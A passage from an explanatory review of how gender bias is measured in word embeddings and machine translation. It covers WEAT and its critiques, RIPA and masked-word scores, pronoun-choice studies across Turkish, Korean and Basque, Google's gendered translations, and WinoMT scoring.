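- **Science and the arts.** The science words included "physics", "NASA" and "Einstein", while the arts words included "Shakespeare". The attributes were again words for men and women, mostly for relatives.

| Test | IAT effect size (people) | WEAT effect size (GloVe) | p-value (GloVe, rounded up) | WEAT effect size (word2vec) |
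|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.54 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ | 1.89 |
| Mathematics and arts, male and female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.97 |
| Science and arts, male and female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 10⁻² | 1.24 |

In all three gender tests, the embedding matched the stereotype. Relative to family words, men's names were closer to career words than women's names were, and mathematics and science were closer than the arts to words for men. Other tests covered race, illness and age. For example, European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were. Every association the researchers tested in GloVe had the same direction as in the human studies.

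The last column of the table shows the results of repeating the tests on the word2vec embedding of Google News articles. Nine of the ten tests were again significant. The exception was the test comparing the names of young and old people, where the effect almost vanished (−0.08). The researchers suggested this was because several of the words were too rare in the news text. The draft by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, had stated that all the word2vec tests were significant, so the 2017 version is the one to rely on.

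These results support the claim that embeddings contain gender stereotypes. They are less direct evidence of stereotypes about occupations, because the three gender tests use first names and school subjects, not jobs. The paper uses "programmer" and "nurse" to explain the method, but none of the ten tests compares lists of occupations.

### WEFAT and women's share of each occupation

For occupations, Caliskan and colleagues developed a companion test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It has one list of target words instead of two, and checks whether each word's score predicts a fact about the world, such as the percentage of women in a job. The score is the same difference of mean cosines as before, divided by a standard deviation calculated for that word alone:

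WEFAT score of w = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B

When list A contains the words for women and list B the words for men, a higher score means a stronger association with women. The researchers scored 50 occupations in the GloVe embedding and compared the scores with the percentage of women in each occupation, taken from US labour statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90, so the percentage of women accounted for about 81% of the variation in the scores.

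This is a closer match than Garg and colleagues found in the Google News embedding, where women's share explained about half of the variation. The two studies used different occupations, embeddings and scores, so it is unclear which of these made the difference. The choice of occupations could matter. Most job titles in the statistics have several words, but the embedding has vectors only for single words, so Caliskan and colleagues shortened titles where they could, turning "chemical engineer" into "engineer", and dropped the others.

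The researchers also applied WEFAT to 50 first names that both men and women have, such as "Kelly" and "Taylor". The scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census. Some names, such as "Will", are also ordinary words, so they removed the 20% of names whose vectors were least similar to those of other names.

A high correlation shows that the scores put the occupations in roughly the right order and spacing. It does not show that a score of zero corresponds to a job with equal numbers of men and women, or whether the embedding reflects the workforce or the stereotype. The regression by Garg and colleagues suggested that it reflects the stereotype.

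### What the p-value is about

Caliskan and colleagues emphasize that effect sizes and p-values from WEAT do not mean the same thing as those from the IAT. The IAT tests people, so a small p-value suggests that other people would show the same association. In WEAT, the "subjects" are words, and a small p-value shows that the target words separate more cleanly than arbitrary groupings of the same words would. It does not measure how opinions vary among the people who wrote the text.

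The scores of 1.81 and 0.72 therefore do not show that the embedding associates women with family more strongly than people do, because the first is scaled by variation between words and the second by variation between people. An embedding resembles an average over everyone who contributed to the training corpus, which removes most of the individual variation. People who write on the web are also not a representative sample of any population.

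"Implicit" may also be the wrong word for what WEAT detects. The IAT requires quick responses so that people have little chance to adjust them. Web text contains considered opinions as well as unconsidered habits of speech, and *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that WEAT does not distinguish between the two. This affects what the test can show about human psychology more than what it shows about embeddings, since a translation system learns from both kinds of text.

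Even in people, an implicit association does not necessarily affect behaviour. The 2016 draft by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cites an experiment in which IAT scores did not predict how cooperatively people treated others. WEAT began as a way to show that embeddings reproduce human associations. Researchers later came to use it as a predictor of bias, by a route that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call "somewhat muddy". The 2017 paper mentions stereotyped translations from Turkish, but does not test whether the associations in an embedding caused them.

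### Does WEAT overestimate bias?

The best-known technical criticism of WEAT is *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019), which argues that the test systematically overestimates bias. One of its two arguments is that a difference in word frequency can look like a difference in association. Common words tend to have longer vectors in GloVe and word2vec, and cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths.

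Suppose the vector for "door" has a length of 2 and a dot product of 2 with both "man" and "woman". By the researchers' definition, "door" is unbiased. But if "man" is more common and its vector has length 2.5, while the vector for "woman" has length 2, then the cosine similarity of "door" is 0.4 with "man" and 0.5 with "woman", so "door" appears to be associated with women. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, an unbiased word gets a score of zero only if the two attribute words are equally frequent.

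How much this matters depends on the word lists. The researchers accept that most gender attribute words have a counterpart of similar frequency, such as "girl" and "boy", and they consider other lists, such as pleasant and unpleasant words, more vulnerable. This is more doubtful for "he" and "she", since masculine pronouns are often more frequent. The effect size also subtracts one target list's score from the other's, so a distortion that affects both equally cancels out.

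The proof is also narrower than the word "overestimates" suggests, because it covers only words with no real association, for which any error is an exaggeration. For a word that is associated with men, a longer vector for "man" would lower the cosine similarity and make the association look weaker. Later work still repeats the broader claim. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), for example, gives it as a reason to treat WEAT results with caution.

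The other argument is that when each target list has only one word, the standard deviation is always half the difference between the two associations, so d is always 2 or −2, however small that difference is. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "door" with "curtain" and found that "door" was more associated with men when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but with women when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had an effect size of 2 and a reported p-value of 0.

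Part of this demonstration depends on the formula for the p-value, which counts only divisions with a larger S than the real one. Two target words can be divided in only two ways, the real one and its reverse, so if the real division gives the larger S, the p-value is 0. Caliskan and colleagues describe the p-value in words as the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one. That definition would count the real division too, making the p-value 0.5. They also used at least six words in every list because comparisons of single words are unreliable.

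The example shows that the largest possible effect size can correspond to a tiny gap, which was 0.021 for "door" and "curtain" with the first pair of attributes. It also shows that the choice of attribute words can reverse the result, even when both pairs seem to represent gender equally well. Both points also apply to longer lists.

### An alternative that can be compared with the text

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a different measure, the relational inner product association (RIPA). It uses the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues, scaled to a length of 1. If b is this direction, the score of a word w is the dot product

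RIPA(w) = w · b

Unlike cosine similarity, this does not divide by the lengths of the vectors for "man" and "woman", so a difference in frequency between them no longer creates an association. RIPA also has a direct interpretation in terms of the training corpus. For a gender direction based on a single pair, x and y, in an ideal word2vec embedding,

RIPA(w) = K × log [ P(w | x) / P(w | y) ]

where K depends on the pair but not on w. The logarithm is the same log ratio of rates that gave "nurse" a value of 1.79 in the invented corpus of the previous section. Researchers can therefore calculate how gendered a word should be according to the text, and compare this with how gendered it is in the embedding.

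Ethayarajh and colleagues compared gender associations in the text of Wikipedia with those in a word2vec embedding of it, using ten gender pairs. For 200 randomly chosen words, the average strength of the association hardly changed, at 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the embedding, but for 68 words from stereotyped analogies it rose from 0.253 to 0.450. Negative values are feminine on their scale, and "nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047 and "housekeeper" from −0.132 to −0.927. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", also became even more strongly gendered on average.

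Their explanation is that words can become close without appearing together. Compressing the text into a few hundred numbers per word can strengthen the association between "nurse" and words for women because they appear near the same other words. If so, the embedding method adds to the stereotype in the text.

Some of the increase may be due to how the words were chosen. The stereotyped words came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in another word2vec embedding. Words chosen because they are strongly gendered in one embedding are likely to be strongly gendered in a similar one, even if their gender associations in the text are weaker. The comparison also relies on estimates of two constants, which affect the sizes of all the corpus associations, although the lack of change for random words suggests that the estimates are not badly wrong.

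"Doctor" scored slightly feminine both in the text (−0.135) and in the embedding (−0.059), contrary to the usual stereotype. If a system trained on similar text translated doctors as men, the position of this vector would not explain it, but the greater overall frequency of "he" might, as with "cook" in the invented corpus.

RIPA is also limited because it needs pairs of words that differ in only one respect. Such pairs exist for gender but not for many other contrasts, such as pleasant and unpleasant. In GloVe, the word-specific terms make the score harder to interpret. RIPA has no p-value either. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend this by arguing that whether an association is accidental depends on how often the words occur together in the text, which the vectors do not record.

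### Word lists, rare words and crowded spaces

Individual words can strongly influence a WEAT score, as the rare words "astronomy" and "hers" did in Brunet and colleagues' newspaper corpus. Names are particularly vulnerable because many are rare. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) cites a finding by Wolfe and Caliskan that WEAT scores for names common among ethnic minorities correlate strongly with how often those names occur.

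Cosine similarity works best when vectors spread out evenly in all directions, but in many models they lie in a narrow region, so even unrelated words have similar vectors. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen vectors is 0.997 in GPT-2, an early language model, compared with 0.19 in the paper's GloVe embeddings and 0.06 in its word2vec embeddings.

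Ono and colleagues corrected for this by centring the vectors at zero and rescaling the space so that they varied equally in every direction. They ran the ten original tests on seven models before and after the correction. Of the 70 results, 12 were statistically significant only before the correction and 10 only after it. Crowding can therefore hide associations as well as exaggerate them, which is another reason to doubt that WEAT's errors all go in one direction.

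The correction affected some gender tests more than others. The effect size for career and family fell only from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec and from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe, but the mathematics and science tests were no longer statistically significant in word2vec. These two results therefore depend on a technical choice, though this does not mean that the original results were wrong. In word2vec, the correction made cosine similarity agree slightly less with human judgements of word similarity on one standard benchmark and slightly more on another, so there is little reason to trust the corrected scores more.

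The correction is much better justified in GPT-2, where it raised agreement with human judgements on one benchmark from 0.26 to 0.62. It also changed the effect size for mathematics and the arts from −0.58 to 0.69, reversing the apparent direction of the association, although neither result was significant. An uncorrected WEAT score from such a model is hard to interpret.

Evidence from other text also supports the career and family result. *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language* used embeddings of more than 65 million words from conversations, books, films and television, for children as well as adults. Gender stereotypes about work and home appeared consistently across these sources. This makes the association of men with careers and women with family the best supported of the three gender findings. But a list of career words such as "salary" provides little evidence about particular occupations,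 such as nursing or engineering.

### Other languages, whole sentences and hidden words

*Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) translated the WEAT lists into six more languages to create XWEAT. The scores depended on the embedding method as well as the text. Surprisingly, biases were less pronounced in embeddings trained on social media. Grammatical gender can also distort the scores of translated lists. For example, the Spanish word for science, "ciencia", is feminine. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) presents a multilingual version that changes the test statistic so that the two target lists can have different lengths, which helps if some words have no suitable translation.

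Another extension, the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), covers contextual embeddings, in which a word's vector changes with the sentence. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May and colleagues, 2019) introduced SEAT, which puts each word into a simple sentence and compares the vectors of the whole sentences. *MABEL* (2022) gives "This is a" followed by the word as an example. The calculation is otherwise the same as in WEAT.

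SEAT found many significant associations, but its results varied in ways that were hard to explain. May and colleagues suspect that the test sentences are less neutral than they look, and that small differences in how a model handles them affect the scores. They warn that the results may not apply beyond the words and sentences tested. This is a serious limitation for translation, where occupations and gender cues appear in all kinds of sentences.

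*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita and colleagues, 2019) avoids cosine similarity altogether. BERT, the model it examines, learns by predicting hidden words, so the researchers could hide the first word of "He is a programmer" and see how probable the model considered "he". They divided this by the probability of "he" when the occupation was hidden as well:

association of "he" with the occupation = log [ P("he" when the occupation is visible) / P("he" when the occupation is hidden) ]

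Subtracting the corresponding value for "she" gives the bias score. Kurita and colleagues report that this score reveals bias more effectively than cosine-similarity measures. It also uses the model's predictions, which are closer to what a system does than the angle between two vectors.

Dividing by the probability with the occupation hidden separates the effect of the occupation from the model's general preference for "he", but a translation system's choice of pronoun depends on both. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 50% and "she" 20% when the occupation is hidden, and 30% and 25% when the occupation is "nurse". The association is log 0.6, or −0.51, for "he" and log 1.25, or 0.22, for "she". The bias score is the difference, −0.73, which makes "nurse" a feminine word, but the model would still choose "he".

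## Which gender do translation systems choose when the source sentence gives none?

An association score does not determine which pronoun a translation system will write, so the direct way to find out is to give the system a sentence that leaves the gender open. Finnish, Hungarian and Basque are as useful for this as Turkish, because they also have no separate words for "he" and "she".

### "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire."

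In the best-known example, from Caliskan and colleagues, Google Translate turned the Turkish sentences "O bir doktor" and "O bir hemşire" into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse", although the originals differ only in the occupation and neither gives a gender. The researchers got the same result from Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Persian, and also got stereotyped pronouns when translating the Turkish into Spanish, Portuguese, Russian, German and French. Princeton University's press release on the study, *Biased bots* (2017), showed screenshots of both translations. The blog StatsChat (2016) pointed out that it is hard to do better with a single pronoun, since "he", "she" and "they" are all possible for both sentences.

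A longer list of Google's translations from Turkish, which Quartz published in 2017, follows gender stereotypes less consistently. Google used "she" for the nurse, the nanny and the teacher, and "he" for the soldier, the engineer and the president. But it also used "he" for a secretary, a hairdresser, a florist and a belly dancer. Hairdresser and florist were both feminine occupations in Altinok's later embedding of Turkish web text, so an association with women in the source language may not be enough to produce "she". Quartz also got "she" for a doctor when translating from Estonian, although Caliskan and colleagues had reported the usual stereotype for that language.

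Caliskan-Islam and colleagues connected these translations to embeddings in their 2016 draft. They tested the 50 occupations from their comparison with labour statistics and got "he" for most and "she" for about a quarter. They wrote that the gender association of an occupation's vector "almost perfectly predicts" the pronoun, but they gave no figure for this, and the claim does not appear in the 2017 paper.

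Even a prediction that good would not show that embeddings caused the translations. The GloVe vectors were not part of Google's system, and the two could agree because both were built from similar text. The vectors also closely matched the share of women in each job, so labour statistics might have predicted the pronouns almost as well. If "she" appeared for only a quarter of the jobs, an occupation probably needed a strong association with women before the system stopped writing "he", much like the cook in the invented corpus.

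### A thousand occupations in twelve languages

Prates, Avelar and Lamb ran the first large test in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018). They took 1,019 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and put each into a sentence meaning "He/she is an engineer" in 12 languages: Malay, Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian, Armenian, Bengali, Japanese, Turkish, Yoruba, Basque, Swahili and Chinese. They then translated the sentences into English with Google Translate and counted the pronouns. The results apply to the service as it was in 2018.

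Overall, 58.9% of the translations had a masculine pronoun, 11.8% a feminine one and 15.9% a neutral one. The researchers could not find a pronoun in the rest. For some of the 22 occupational fields, the table compares the pronouns in the translations with women's share of US workers.

| Field | Women among workers | "She" | "He" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | 87.1% | 25.0% | 43.8% | 17.2% |
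| Education, training and library | 73.0% | 23.5% | 53.0% | 9.1% |
| Office and administrative support | 72.2% | 11.0% | 58.8% | 17.0% |
| Legal | 52.8% | 11.9% | 72.6% | 10.7% |
| Life, physical and social science | 47.4% | 5.9% | 73.3% | 10.0% |
| Management | 39.8% | 11.2% | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Production | 28.9% | 14.3% | 51.2% | 18.2% |
| Computer and mathematical | 25.5% | 4.2% | 66.1% | 14.1% |
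| Architecture and engineering | 16.2% | 2.3% | 72.7% | 10.9% |
| Construction and extraction | 3.0% | 8.6% | 61.9% | 17.5% |

Prates and colleagues accepted that a system might reflect the society that produced its training corpus, and called it biased only if it used masculine pronouns more often than men's share of the jobs would justify. Women's share of US jobs, averaged over all the occupations, was 35.9%, three times the frequency of "she" in the translations. Part of this gap arises because some translations used a neutral pronoun or none. Among translations with either "he" or "she", 16.6% used "she", still less than half of women's average share of the jobs.

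The office jobs are the clearest sign of a masculine default. Women hold 72% of those jobs, but Google's translations used "he" more than five times as often as "she". A system that always picks the likelier pronoun can exaggerate a majority, but in this case it would have used "she" for most office workers.

Occupational stereotypes also had an effect, although the paper reports that women's share of a job and the frequency of "she" are not correlated. Its evidence is a pair of histograms, which show how many occupations fall into each band but not whether the same occupations are high in both. The averages for the 22 fields suggest that the two are correlated, with a coefficient of about 0.75, though averages over groups tend to correlate more strongly than individual cases do. For every ten percentage points more women in a field, "she" was only about two points more frequent. On that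 trend, a field with no men would get "she" in about 24% of translations. The order of the fields by frequency of "she" seems to be roughly their order by women's share of the workers, but the frequency was lower than that share in nearly all of them.

The size of that shift depended heavily on the source language. Among translations using "he" or "she", "she" made up about 4% from Turkish and Malay, but 38% from Finnish and 37% from Hungarian, close to women's actual share of the jobs. In healthcare, "she" was significantly more common than "he" in translations from both Finnish and Hungarian. The translations from Japanese never used "she". All the translations were into English, so the frequency of "he" in English text cannot be the whole explanation. The paired sentences available for each language, or the source sentences themselves, may have differed.

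The second possibility applies to Hungarian, because one of the paper's examples uses "ápolónő" for "nurse". The ending "-nő" means "woman", so this supposedly neutral sentence contains a gender cue. Other titles with that ending would have inflated the Hungarian result. Basque was unusual in another way, with neutral pronouns in 59% of translations and "he" in only 5%. The Basque test sentence has no pronoun, which may have made a gendered one less likely in the translation.

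The pattern extends beyond jobs to adjectives. The researchers tested 21 of them, and the translations used "she" in 36% of the sentences with "shy" and in none with "guilty".

### Volume and stereotype in Korean

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019) tested Korean, which was missing from that list, in *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*. They collected 735 occupations and 324 positive or negative descriptions of a person, and put each into four sentences, using either an informal or a formal way of referring to the person, with or without a polite ending. They ran the resulting 4,236 sentences through Google Translate and two Korean services, Naver Papago and Kakao.

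To compare the systems, they defined an index. If p_w, p_m and p_n are the shares of translations with feminine, masculine and neutral wording, the score for a set of sentences is

P = √(p_w × p_m + p_n)

The score is 1 if every translation is neutral and 0 if every translation has the same gender. With no neutral translations, the highest possible score is 0.5, which requires an equal split between masculine and feminine. The final index is the average score over seven overlapping sets of sentences.

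| System | "She", informal sentences | "She", formal sentences | "She", occupations | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 20.3% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.299 |
| Naver Papago | 19.2% | 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.250 |
| Kakao | 3.2% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.118 |

Neutral wording such as "the person" made up less than 0.5% of the translations in every set. The most surprising result is the contrast between informal and formal sentences, which used the same occupations and descriptions. Cho and colleagues suspect that formal texts in the training corpora are more often by and about men. The polite ending made much less difference than formality did.

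They separate two sources of bias that correspond closely to the masculine default and the stereotype error. "Volume bias" comes from the greater number of men in the corpora, and "social bias" comes from prejudices about particular words. The two can offset each other. Google produced more feminine pronouns than Kakao partly because it translated fashion designers and hairdressers as women, while Kakao translated nearly everybody as a man. A system that produces "she" more often is therefore not necessarily less biased.

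The index cannot distinguish a system that follows stereotypes from one that picks genders at random. If half the occupations in a test are stereotypically female, both systems score about 0.5. The score measures how evenly the genders appear but not which occupations get which gender, so the list of occupations behind it matters as much as the number. Papago, oddly, often made engineers and researchers women and cooks men, which the study's researchers took as a sign that Naver had deliberately adjusted its system.

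### Four commercial systems for Turkish

For *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021), Ciora, Iren and Alikhani returned to Turkish, testing four commercial systems in April 2021 on sentences meaning "He/she is a ...". They took the job titles from Turkish and US government lists, keeping the 1,617 occupations that exist in both countries. Earlier studies had used an intermediary translator to produce the Turkish wording.

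"She" appeared in 1.11% of Google's translations, 1.18% of Amazon's, 3.83% of Microsoft's and 5.07% of SYSTRAN's. Women made up 31.78% of the workforce in Turkey and 47% in the United States. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because each job title counts once however many people hold it, and a long official list can contain dozens of narrow industrial titles held by few people, mostly men. But the translations also failed to match the workforce within broad occupational groups. The systems almost never used "she" in groups where women were a minority, and used it occasionally where women were at least half. They consistently used "she" for nurses, fashion designers and beauticians.

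The few feminine pronouns were also fragile. All four adjectives that the researchers added before the job title turned some women into men:

- **"Very good"** changed 13% of the feminine pronouns to masculine ones.
- **"Good"** changed 15%.
- **"Bad"** changed 34%.
- **"Very bad"** changed 38%.

Less than 0.5% of the masculine pronouns became feminine. In one change from feminine to masculine, an intensive care nurse was "she", but a very bad intensive care nurse was "he". Since even praise turned some pronouns masculine, one possible explanation is that any extra word weakens the link between "nurse" and "she", so the system defaults to "he". That would not explain why criticism had a larger effect. The percentages for feminine pronouns are based on fewer than 200 translations, so small differences between them mean little.

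The researchers also used 97 adjectives that Turkish students had given when describing men and women in an earlier study. Of the sentences translated with "she", 83% contained an adjective that the students had mostly applied to women. When the researchers changed "He/she is ..." to "He/she is someone who is ...", 74% of the feminine pronouns became masculine. Turkish speakers, too, tend to imagine a man when they hear neutral words for a person, according to linguistic work cited in the paper. In the Korean results, the word for "person" may therefore have mattered more than the formality, since the formal sentences referred to "ku salam", literally "the person".

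The masculine default also appeared in translation from English into Turkish, which has one basic word for "brother" and "sister". In a sentence about a soccer player, Google translated "my sister" as "female sibling" but "my brother" as just "sibling". Across the four systems, 48% of sentences about men lost the gender in translation, compared with 25% of those about women. All the translations that lost a woman's gender contained "yeğen", the Turkish word for both "niece" and "nephew".

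### Basque in 2026

These three studies tested systems that are now outdated. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, tested newer ones, including large language models. They translated WinoMT's English sentences into Basque, which removed the gender cues in the pronouns. After correcting the translations by hand and deleting duplicates, they had 1,827 sentences.

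They had 15 systems translate these into Spanish and 14 into French. The systems included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Google Translate, three Basque translation services and several open models. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the occupations in the translations, with 95.5% accuracy in a manual check of 100 sentences. The researchers read the gender from the article or the noun's ending.

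Every system preferred masculine forms in both languages. The researchers compared the feminine share for each occupation with July 2025 figures from the Basque public employment service:

| System | Correlation with workforce, Spanish | Correlation with workforce, French |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| NLLB-200 (open translation model) | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Latxa 70B (Llama adapted to Basque) | 0.41 | 0.35 |
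| Google Translate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

A high correlation is not necessarily good, because a system that followed every stereotype would also have one. A system can also default to the masculine for most occupations and still have a high correlation if it ranks them correctly, which is roughly what GPT-5 did. Claude Sonnet 4 hardly distinguished between the occupations. Both models have since had successors, which may behave differently.

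For individual jobs, the researchers used a ratio from Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues:

masculine score = (share of masculine translations / men's share of the job) − 1

A score of 0 means that the share of masculine forms matches the share of men in the workforce, and 1 means twice as many masculine forms as expected. Housekeeper had the most extreme score, 23.4 for Spanish, which corresponds to masculine forms in roughly 85% of translations. Women hold 96.5% of these jobs in the Basque Country. The score is so high partly because the expected masculine share was tiny; if half of all housekeepers were men, the same 85% would give a score of only 0.7. Tailors, receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers are also mostly women, but the systems overwhelmingly used masculine forms for them too. Nurse was the only occupation for which several systems used mainly feminine forms, at a rate close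 to women's real share of the job.

These errors resemble those with the French secretaries described earlier, and a stereotype cannot explain them. However, a masculine noun in Spanish or French is weaker evidence of bias than "he" in English, because Spanish and French speakers conventionally use the masculine for a person of unknown gender. The systems may have learned this grammatical rule as well as an assumption about whether men or women do the work.

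A second test reversed the direction, translating from Spanish and English into Basque. The researchers wrote masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences and checked whether systems translated one version better. Most differences were small and not statistically significant. The Basque service Batua scored higher for masculine Spanish sentences on both quality measures, while NLLB-200 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher for feminine English sentences on one measure. The preference for men therefore appears mainly when a system has to supply a gender.

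### Google's two translations

In November 2017, a Google spokesperson called such patterns "unsolved problems in computer science" in a press report archived by the AI Incident Database. According to *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018), the service had always given one translation per query, even when both a feminine and a masculine form were possible. In December 2018, its website began showing both forms for single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and for phrases and sentences translated from Turkish into English.

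The Turkish version worked in three steps, which Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes:

1. **Detecting an open gender.** A list of pronouns was not enough, because Turkish often omits them. "Biliyor mu?" can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?" without containing "o". Google therefore trained a classifier on thousands of sentences that people had labelled as neutral or not. It estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous.
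2. **Producing both versions.** Engineers divided the training sentences into those with feminine, masculine and ungendered words, and put a marker before the source sentence to request a gender. With the feminine marker, "O bir doktor" became "She is a doctor". Without a marker, the system gave its default translation.
3. **Checking the result.** Google showed both versions only if each had the requested gender and they were otherwise identical. If the wording differed in any other way, the user saw only the default.

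The last step seriously limited the method, because the separate markers often led to small differences in wording. In 2020 Google reported that the method had failed to show both versions for up to 40% of eligible queries. Its replacement first translates the sentence as usual and then rewrites the result in the other gender, for example by changing "He is a doctor" to "She is a doctor". This keeps the rest of the sentence the same and removes the need for a classifier for every source language. Google used it to start showing both versions for translations from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian into English and from English into Spanish.

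The feature still existed in June 2026. Google told users then that a message would alert them when there was more than one correct translation, but that the feature did not work with all of the service's options. The 2024 version of this guidance, *Get gendered translations*, says that feminine and masculine translations are both available for single words in several languages, but for short phrases and sentences in fewer. The feminine version comes first in English because the labels are in alphabetical order. In 2018 Johnson had also planned to address non-binary gender, but the 2024 guidance mentions only masculine and feminine translations.

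Showing two versions works well when a sentence has two correct translations. The user can see "She is a doctor" even if the model still associates doctors with men and gives "he" a much higher probability. The default also remains wherever the feature does not apply. Ciora and colleagues found "she" in only 1.11% of Google's translations from Turkish more than two years after the change, which suggests that they were recording this default. The translations that Murillo and colleagues got through Google's interface for software developers still favoured the masculine in 2026.

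## Do systems follow the stereotype even when the sentence states the gender?

The Basque sentences in the previous section had lost the gender cues of their English originals. WinoMT, the test set they came from, has those cues, so it can be used to test whether a system uses them. Researchers have used it to compare translation systems and to check whether changes to embeddings or training text help.

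### How WinoMT works

Stanovsky and colleagues built WinoMT by combining Winogender and WinoBias, two sets of English sentences that other researchers had written to test whether programs can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence mentions people by their role, usually an occupation, and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. About 1,820 sentences have a masculine pronoun, about as many have a feminine one, and the other 240 have a neutral one. People agree on whom the pronoun refers to about 95% of the time.

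WinoMT also balances sentences that fit occupational gender stereotypes, based on US labour statistics, against sentences that contradict them. A sentence that calls a nurse "she" is pro-stereotypical, and one that calls a doctor "she" is anti-stereotypical. Each kind has its own subset of 1,584 sentences.

"The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation" is an anti-stereotypical sentence. The scoring has three steps:

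1. **Translation.** The system translates the sentence into Spanish, writing "el doctor" and "la enfermera".
2. **Alignment.** A program matches the English words with the Spanish ones and finds that "el doctor" corresponds to "the doctor".
3. **Gender detection.** A grammar tool classifies "el doctor" as masculine. The pronoun "her" makes the doctor a woman, so this is an error.

Translating "the nurse" as "la enfermera" does not affect the score, because the English sentence does not state the nurse's gender. The method needs no human translation for comparison, so it is easy to extend to more languages.

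To check the automatic steps, native speakers judged 100 translations for each combination of system and language. They agreed with the program 87% of the time on average, and with each other 90% of the time. Some of the program's errors occur because the contracted article "l'" in French and Italian does not show gender, and because some occupations have only one form, such as the French "soldat" (soldier).

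### The results in 2019

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems and two academic ones, covering eight target languages. Besides accuracy, they reported two gaps, using the F1 score, which takes account of both missed and false cases. One is the gap between masculine and feminine sentences, and the other is the gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. These are some of the results for the commercial systems:

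| System and target language | Accuracy | Masculine–feminine gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google Translate, French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Google Translate, Italian | 39.6% | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0% | 49.4 | 5.3 |

The last two rows show that the masculine default and the stereotype error can occur separately. Microsoft's German translations were equally good for men and women, but much better when the person fitted the stereotype. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations were far better for men, with little difference between the two kinds of occupation. All of these systems have changed since, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

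Google's system can translate a pronoun correctly and still give the occupation it refers to the wrong gender. In "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen", it translated "she" correctly into Spanish as "ella" but "the baker" as the masculine "el panadero". When the researchers changed "the baker" to "the pretty baker", Google wrote "la panadera bonita". Adding "pretty" or "handsome" throughout the test raised Google's accuracy in Spanish from 53.1% to 63.5%. The system could therefore produce the feminine forms, and a stereotyped adjective beside the noun sometimes led it to do so when a pronoun later in the sentence had not. Adding adjectives is an impractical remedy, however, because one would first have to know whom the pronoun refers to.

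### Why accuracy can mislead

A system can get all the pro-stereotypical sentences in WinoMT right without using the pronoun, by making every nurse a woman and every doctor a man. *The power of Prompts* (2024) reports that Google Translate, translating from English into Spanish, was 89.8% accurate on the pro-stereotypical sentences but only 66.9% accurate on the anti-stereotypical ones.

Averaging the two subsets does not fully solve this, because very different systems can have the same average. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, therefore proposed minimal pair accuracy. A minimal pair is two sentences that are identical except for the gender of the pronoun:

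- The analyst consulted with the librarian because **she** knows a lot about books.
- The analyst consulted with the librarian because **he** knows a lot about books.

In Italian, the librarian should be "la bibliotecaria" in the first sentence and "il bibliotecario" in the second. A system gets credit only if both are right:

minimal pair accuracy = pairs with both translations correct / all pairs

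The table shows how four imaginary systems would score if half the occupations were stereotypically male and half stereotypically female.

| Imaginary system | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Average | Minimal pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the stereotype | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always uses the masculine | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Picks a gender at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
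| Always follows the pronoun | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three systems have the same average, although none of them uses the pronoun. Minimal pair accuracy gives no credit to a system that always assigns an occupation the same gender, for whatever reason. It is also easier to compare with chance, since guessing separately for each sentence would get both sentences in a pair right 25% of the time.

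### English to Italian

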